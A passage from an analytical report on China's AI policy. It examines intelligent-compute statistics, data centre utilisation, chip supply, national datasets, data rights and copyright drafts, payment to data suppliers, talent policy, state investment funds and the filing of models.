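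However, an owner who leaves expensive chips idle until the wind picks up may lose more than the cheap power saves, because the chips lose value whether or not they run. Flexible scheduling suits jobs that can wait and centres with spare capacity. Tian Lei, of the NDRC's energy institute, says in Economic Daily that new centres take a long time to fill, so a grid company that builds for their full demand risks wasting money. Large AI training jobs also make a centre's power demand rise and fall sharply, which can disturb the grid. In November 2026 experts were still urging data centres to respond more to the grid's needs and citing pilot projects as proof that they could, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*.

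### How fast is capacity growing?

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent compute at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), a Xinhua report of an MIIT briefing. That growth rate implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, which is consistent with the 788 an MIIT deputy minister announced at the time, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025).

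The same method works for September. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports a 146% rise to 2,592 EFLOPS, which implies 1,054 EFLOPS a year earlier. The March figure comes from *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026).

| End of month | Intelligent compute (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 789 (derived) | | MIIT |
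| September 2025 | 1,054 (derived) | 265 | MIIT |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | MIIT |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | MIIT |

Reported capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, with 801 EFLOPS added, and then grew by 37% in the first half of 2026, with 595 added. This apparently sharp slowdown depends on the December figure, which is the only one from the National Data Administration and follows by far the largest quarterly increase. If capacity had instead grown by equal amounts in the two quarters between MIIT's September and March figures, it would have been about 1,468 EFLOPS in December. The additions in the two half-years would then be 679 and 717, and growth would have slowed only in percentage terms. The large increase before December may be due to the agencies counting differently,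 or many centres may have opened at the end of the year. Some of the growth may also be existing capacity that MIIT found as it connected more provinces to its platform.

### Why EFLOPS say little on their own

The trade site Laoyaoba puts China's intelligent compute at the end of 2024 at 90 EFLOPS. Gu reported a figure of 725 EFLOPS for the same year from the market research firm IDC. The eightfold gap is most likely due to the two figures using different numerical precision. Chips calculate much faster with 16-bit numbers than with longer 32-bit ones. Nvidia's A100, for example, is rated at 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 312 trillion with 16-bit ones, 16 times as many. MIIT labelled its June 2026 total as 16-bit.

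Older targets seem to use the stricter measure. In its 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, MIIT aimed for a total of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it (about 105 EFLOPS) intelligent compute. The 1,590 EFLOPS reported for the end of 2025 is about 15 times as much, but most of the difference probably comes from the change of measure.

Even at the same precision, a total for computing power adds together chips of very different quality. Ten slow chips may have the same combined computing power as one fast chip but train a model more slowly, because they spend more time exchanging data. The total also includes idle machines.

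### Idle centres and full ones

MIIT reported in July 2026 that 71.4% of the country's rack space had equipment in it, though that equipment may be idle. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu, cites figures on actual use from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In 2025 the country's AI centres offered about 3.8 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one AI chip for one hour), and customers used 1.4 billion, or 37%. A research institute of the server maker Inspur estimates average use at about 30%.

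Those figures probably leave out much of the industry. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours. Those chips could provide even the 789 EFLOPS of mid-2025 only if each had almost twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which US rules barred from China that year. The academy may have used an unusual unit, but more likely its count omits many of the machines that large internet companies run for themselves. The essay's evidence doesn't establish that more than half of China's 500 centres stand empty, since low average use can also mean that many centres are partly busy.

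Independent evidence also suggests that China's data centres are not largely empty. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 data centres for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. They call the belief that China's centres are empty a lazy assumption, and note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. They measure capacity by electrical power, which avoids the problem of precision but includes ordinary servers and does not account for the quality of the chips. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost no chips in the company's cloud are idle.

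Both accounts are probably right about different machines. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) describes a shortage of advanced capacity alongside unused lower-grade capacity, and blames incompatible software and poor scheduling. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology singles out centres built by local governments and state-backed companies. Local incentives help to explain these centres, since officials earn credit for investment, racks and PFLOPS, while companies care about the hourly price, according to 赛格大道. Chen (2026) found in *Backlash vs boom* that towns and counties were still scrambling for data centres in July 2026.

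The strongest claim for pooling comes from Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, which helps to run the national supercomputing network. Cao told Xinhua that scheduling across centres had raised the network's use from under 50% to full load, but gave no dates or method. The claim is also hard to reconcile with what a manager at a Shanghai network company told an industry summit in November 2026: "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Officials know much more about the country's machines because of pooling, but there is little public evidence that it has moved much work between them.

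### The supply of chips

Better scheduling can make use of idle machines, but it can't produce the advanced chips that the leading labs lack. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to China. It loosened the rules in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

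Chinese factories do not make enough chips to fill the gap. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million Chinese-made ones. The estimate is rough and doesn't account for how fast each chip is. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent design their own chips and still rent computing abroad, much of it in South-East Asia, which suggests the shortage is real. China has made progress on large clusters. In Zhengzhou, Sugon runs one with 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which People's Daily calls the first of its size built entirely from domestic parts.

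In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had also told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. The rule guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers and gives developers a reason to write software for their chips, which is an aim of measure 9. Until that software improves, the rule will probably also add to the computing capacity that many customers can't easily use.

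## Where are the data, the people and the money to come from?

A company with a good model and enough computing power still needs data to adapt the model, staff to run it and funding. Measures 8, 12 and 13 cover these needs. The National Data Administration publishes figures and drafts rules on data, while many ministries, local governments and companies share responsibility for staff and funding.

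### Datasets by the hundred thousand

General-purpose models learn largely from public text and images. A model that inspects welds or reads scans needs records that factories and hospitals keep private, often in incompatible formats. In measure 8, the State Council therefore asks for high-quality datasets built for particular applications. The National Data Administration's April draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), defines these as processed collections that developers can use directly for training and that improve a model or its applications. The second condition is more demanding because developers have to train and test a model to find out whether a dataset meets it.

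In 2025 the administration and 26 ministries chose 72 leading organisations and set 140 dataset-building tasks, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025). The later totals in the table come from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) and GDN Online (2026). A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes.

| Date | Datasets | Total volume | Average size (derived) |
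|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | over 100,000 | over 890 PB | 8.9 TB |
| End of June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 PB | 13.0 TB |
| August 2026 | over 126,000 | over 1,815 PB | 14.4 TB |

The datasets' total volume doubled in eight months, while their number rose by about a quarter. But volume is a poor measure of usefulness, because an hour of high-definition video can take up as much space as thousands of books.

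The number of datasets is doubtful too. Chongqing had 340 high-quality datasets in 2025, according to a draft of its AI+ plan for 2026–2030, and wants 5,000 by 2030. The 340 are about 0.3% of the national total, though more than 2% of China's people live in the city. Chongqing may be far behind, but more likely the city and the national agency count differently.

Few of the datasets seem easy for outsiders to find. The national dataset service had published just over 1,700 since opening in April 2026, a little over 1% of the total, according to 金融界's automatically written item *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026). Owners may be using the rest themselves or selling them elsewhere. Zhang Xueliang, an economist at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, wrote in Economic Daily in June that some data was not good enough for training, and that departments and regions still lacked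 complete rules for trusting one another with data and sharing the benefits.

The service is meant to be "physically distributed and logically centralized", meaning that data can stay on their owners' machines while a central catalogue describes them. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) ties this design to the state's desire for social control and to its national security aims. The April draft gives that reading some support, since its fields include public security and urban governance, but they also include farming, weather and tourism. A company that shares Hoffman's concern has a reason to keep its data out of the catalogue.

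### Labelling and synthetic data

Labelling raw data means adding the answer that a model should learn, such as the outline of a tumour on a scan. Seven pilot cities, among them Chengdu and Hefei, had labelled over 119 PB by June 2026, up from 85 PB six months earlier, and employed about 140,000 people in the work. The administration wants models to label the data first and people to correct the labels. It also wants certified experts to label specialised material. The cost per label will rise as AI moves into skilled work, because labelling will need doctors to mark tumours rather than students to mark cars in photographs.

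Synthetic data comes from a model or a simulator. The April draft recommends it where real examples are scarce or expensive, such as failures of a machine that rarely breaks. However, a simulator produces only the failures its programmers thought of, and a model trained on another model's output can learn that model's mistakes, so developers still need real cases to check the result.

### Who may train on what?

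Several companies can hold the same data at once, so ordinary ownership rules fit data badly. Chinese policy instead separates the rights to hold data, to use it and to "operate" it, which includes supplying it to others. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft rules that apply these rights to AI.

Suppose a factory's machine tools send performance records to their manufacturer. Under the draft, the factory may obtain a copy, train a model on it or pass it to an AI company. The manufacturer needs the factory's explicit permission to do the same. A contractor that only labels the records gets no rights in them unless the law or a contract provides otherwise. If a contract to sell data doesn't say what the data may be used for, the buyer may train models on it, within the law and other people's rights. This default favours AI developers, because a seller who objects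 to training has to prohibit it in the contract.

The draft also reduces the risk of buying data. Courts and regulators could treat a registration certificate as evidence that a buyer took reasonable care. If the data later prove unlawful, the developer could still keep its rights in the finished model after accepting any legal liability. This protection is valuable to developers because retraining a large model is expensive, but it does less for people and companies whose data was used improperly, since the model would stay in use. Public comment runs until 6 December 2026, and the administration may still change the rules.

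Copyright is even less settled. *Intellectual Property 2026*, a lawyers' guide (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2026), advises that China has no clear general exception for text and data mining, and that developers cannot safely assume training is exempt. Existing rules require providers of generative AI to use lawfully sourced data and respect intellectual property.

The law firm CMS describes a judgment of 30 December 2024, in a case against a Hangzhou AI company, as China's first to find that training an AI model can be fair use. CMS reports that courts are more lenient about training than about what a model produces. But developers can't infer from the Hangzhou case that all training is safe. According to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026), a Shanghai court later upheld a ruling against a user who had trained and published image models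 based on an animation character, though it cleared the platform.

Officials have wavered on the same question. In its April draft the data agency proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use". In *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026), Trivium China judged the final June version weaker and inferred that the authorities were struggling with intellectual property. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) reported that Hu Kaizhong, a law professor who also holds a post at a National Copyright Administration research centre, argued in July that most AI training in China fails the fair-use standard.

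The Supreme People's Court refined its general fair-use rules, effective 1 September, according to Lexis China's *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes*. A week later, the copyright administration's plan for 2026–2030 still listed rules on generative AI as something to "research and draft", Southern Metropolis Daily reported. CADE's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* (2026) adds that the plan proposes a fair-use system for training data. China therefore had up to four years to write the rules under the plan.

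Measure 8 also calls for the lawful release of copyrighted content from publicly funded projects. This could supply well-edited Chinese material at low cost, but public funding doesn't necessarily give the state the copyright. An author, an institute and a publisher may each hold part of the rights to a state-funded reference work, and the State Council does not specify who should clear those rights.

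### Paying for data by contribution

A hospital that gives its scans to an AI company pays to prepare them and risks a leak, while the company gets the income. The State Council encourages experiments in paying data suppliers according to the value they contribute.

Suppose a company sets aside 1 million yuan for two hospitals. Hospital A supplied 90,000 scans and hospital B 10,000. The company's model is 60% accurate with neither set, 80% with either alone and 84% with both.

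- **By volume**, A gets 900,000 yuan and B gets 100,000.
- **By improvement, adding A first**, A accounts for 20 of the 24 points gained and gets about 833,000 yuan. B gets about 167,000.
- **By improvement, adding B first**, the two amounts are reversed.
- **By the average of both orders**, each gets 500,000 yuan.

The last method, which economists call the Shapley value, treats the two hospitals evenly, but it requires results for every combination of suppliers. Two suppliers have four combinations, counting the one with neither. Twenty have 1,048,576, and nobody can train a large model that many times. Developers can estimate the value, but it also depends on which test they use. A supplier's rare-disease scans may add nothing to average accuracy and still help save lives. Suppliers can also exploit the method. If a third hospital submitted a copy of A's scans, it would receive part of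 the payment without improving the model.

Paying by use is easier when a product displays identifiable content. In August 2026 Star Market Daily discussed Apple's reported plan to pay news publishers when Siri uses their articles. Li Yanbing, an intellectual property scholar, told the paper that pay-per-use was already a common way to price licences. Apple can count the articles Siri uses, but no such count exists for an article used in training, which slightly changes the model's parameters.

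In July, Yu Ying, deputy head of the National Data Administration, spoke of exploring token-based trading and building a market consensus on "paying for high-quality data", according to 东方财富网's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12万个* (2026). Tokens are the small fragments into which models divide text. They are easy to count, but a single price per token would again pay for volume, so buyers would have to set different prices for different quality. The November draft includes other forms of payment, such as access to a model in exchange for data and free AI tools for artists and writers, though free tools may do little for illustrators who are losing commissions to them.

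Official figures do not show how much suppliers earn. The data industry was worth 6.78 trillion yuan (about $1 trillion) in 2025, but almost three-quarters of that came from products such as AI software and token services. *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (吴 and 刘, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Data Administration still described paid use of datasets as a next step.

### Training staff and keeping them

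Measure 12 addresses a shortage of AI talent at several levels. Schools and universities need teachers who understand AI, companies need people who know both AI and a trade, and labs compete worldwide for a small number of leading researchers. The State Council asks for AI teaching at every level, changes to university majors, more cooperation between colleges and industry, and "unconventional" ways to develop top talent, though it does not define "unconventional".

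Local authorities decide much of what this means in a classroom. Beijing's schools have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025, under a rule the city announced before the Opinions. That is enough time to introduce the subject, but not to train engineers. Chongqing's draft plan calls for a general AI curriculum, practical courses designed with companies, and training for teachers.

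According to the same draft, the city is short of talent, computing power and data. Its only headline target for people is to increase the number of leading scientists and technologists from 12 in 2025 to 20 by 2030. The city could meet that target by hiring from its neighbours, which would not add to the national supply. The number of graduates who enter AI work and stay in it would be a better test of measure 12.

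At the other end of the labour market, the April dataset draft encourages graduates to take up data labelling, including as flexible or project work, and colleges to teach the work. This serves employment policy as much as AI policy. The jobs may not last, because the administration also wants software to do more of the labelling.

The State Council wants employers to judge AI staff by methods that fit their work. An engineer who cuts the cost of a training run by a fifth, like the lecturers who maintain open-source software, may have no published paper to show for it. Judging staff on more than papers would let an employer promote that engineer, but it also gives managers more discretion and so more room for favouritism.

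Equity and stock options address pay. For example, a start-up might give an engineer the right to buy 10,000 shares at 10 yuan each, with a quarter of the options becoming usable each year. If the shares reach 60 yuan, the full grant is worth 500,000 yuan, but an engineer who leaves after one year keeps only a quarter of it. This lets a young company compete for staff with little cash and gives them a reason to stay. But the options are worth little if nobody ever buys the company and it never lists on a stock exchange, so measure 12 depends partly on the exit routes in measure 13.

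Measure 12 also promotes international collaboration, but security policy works against it. Examples are the reported travel restrictions at DeepSeek and the talks on treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence. Engineers carry much of a lab's knowledge in their heads, so a broad rule on leaks could make it legally risky to take a job abroad or even to speak frankly at a conference. Such a rule might keep some people in China, but it could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning if they feared they would be unable to leave again.

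### Why state investors avoid risky firms

Private venture investors expect most of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses. Suppose a state fund puts 10 million yuan into each of ten AI start-ups. Seven fail, two return their 10 million, and one returns 150 million, so the fund has turned 100 million yuan into 170 million. But if auditors examine each investment separately, the fund's manager has to explain seven losses of state assets. The manager also receives little of the gain from the one success, so it is safer to invest in a mature company that hardly needs the money.

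Measure 13 addresses this by calling for better evaluation and risk management of state investment in AI. The State Council sets no acceptable rate of loss, so the measure's value depends on how reviewers treat losses. Guidance issued in January 2025 on government investment funds had already said reviewers should not judge a fund by a single project or year, but a manager may still doubt that an inspector will apply this five years later.

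The State Council wants more "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait many years for a return. A chip company may need ten years to become profitable, and a fund that has to repay its investors after seven would have to sell its stake too early. The State Council also wants better ways to share risk and to exit, meaning to sell a stake through a stock market listing, a takeover or a sale to another fund. Where exits are difficult, Chinese investors often require founders to buy back the shares if the company fails to list by a set date. This makes the investment more like a loan and shifts the risk to the founders, who are least able to bear it.

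The two main national funds are older than the Opinions. The National AI Industry Investment Fund dates from January 2025, and its partners have committed about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). In March 2025 the NDRC announced a national venture capital guidance fund with a life of 20 years, which suits patient capital. The NDRC expected this fund to attract almost 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors for several technologies, not only AI. Neither figure is a sum already invested in AI companies.

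Public procurement helps a young company by giving it income and a customer it can show to others. The April dataset draft would have government departments and state-owned firms budget for data purchases and lead the market in paying for data. It also encourages dataset owners to borrow against their datasets or exchange them for shares. Lenders would then face the valuation problem of the two hospitals, and a dataset could also lose its value when a better one appears.

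Local governments also subsidise customers through computing vouchers. If a city's voucher covers 30% of the price, a start-up that rents 1 million yuan of computing time pays 700,000 yuan and the city pays the data centre the rest. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of such vouchers in July 2025. Vouchers can fill idle machines and help small firms that could not otherwise afford to experiment. But a voucher valid only at local centres works against the national pooling of computing power, and some of the money will go to firms that would have paid the full price.

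### Legislation and the filing of models

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it replaced that entry with a general reference to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI, and measure 13 uses much the same words. This wording commits the government to legislating on AI, but not to a single comprehensive law.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first result. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. The article gives the programme a statutory basis, which the Opinions lack, but does not set detailed duties for AI companies. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that Chinese law defines "generative AI services" but still has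 no statutory definition of "AI system", "foundation models" or "training data".

Measure 13 also calls for better systems of security assessment and filing. According to Global Times, 748 services were on file by the end of 2025, and regulators had cleared 446 of them that year, more than in all earlier years combined. Quicker reviews or more applications could explain the increase. Products that use a model another company has already filed go through a simpler procedure, called registration. Chongqing's draft lists seven filed services and six registered ones. Registration should matter more as AI+ spreads, because most companies will build on someone else's model.

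Under the November data draft, AI companies would have to take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing illegal content or infringing privacy, trade secrets and copyright. A company that had followed the rules and taken those steps could cite this to reduce or avoid liability. The draft does not define "reasonable", so companies would learn the standard from later guidance or the courts.
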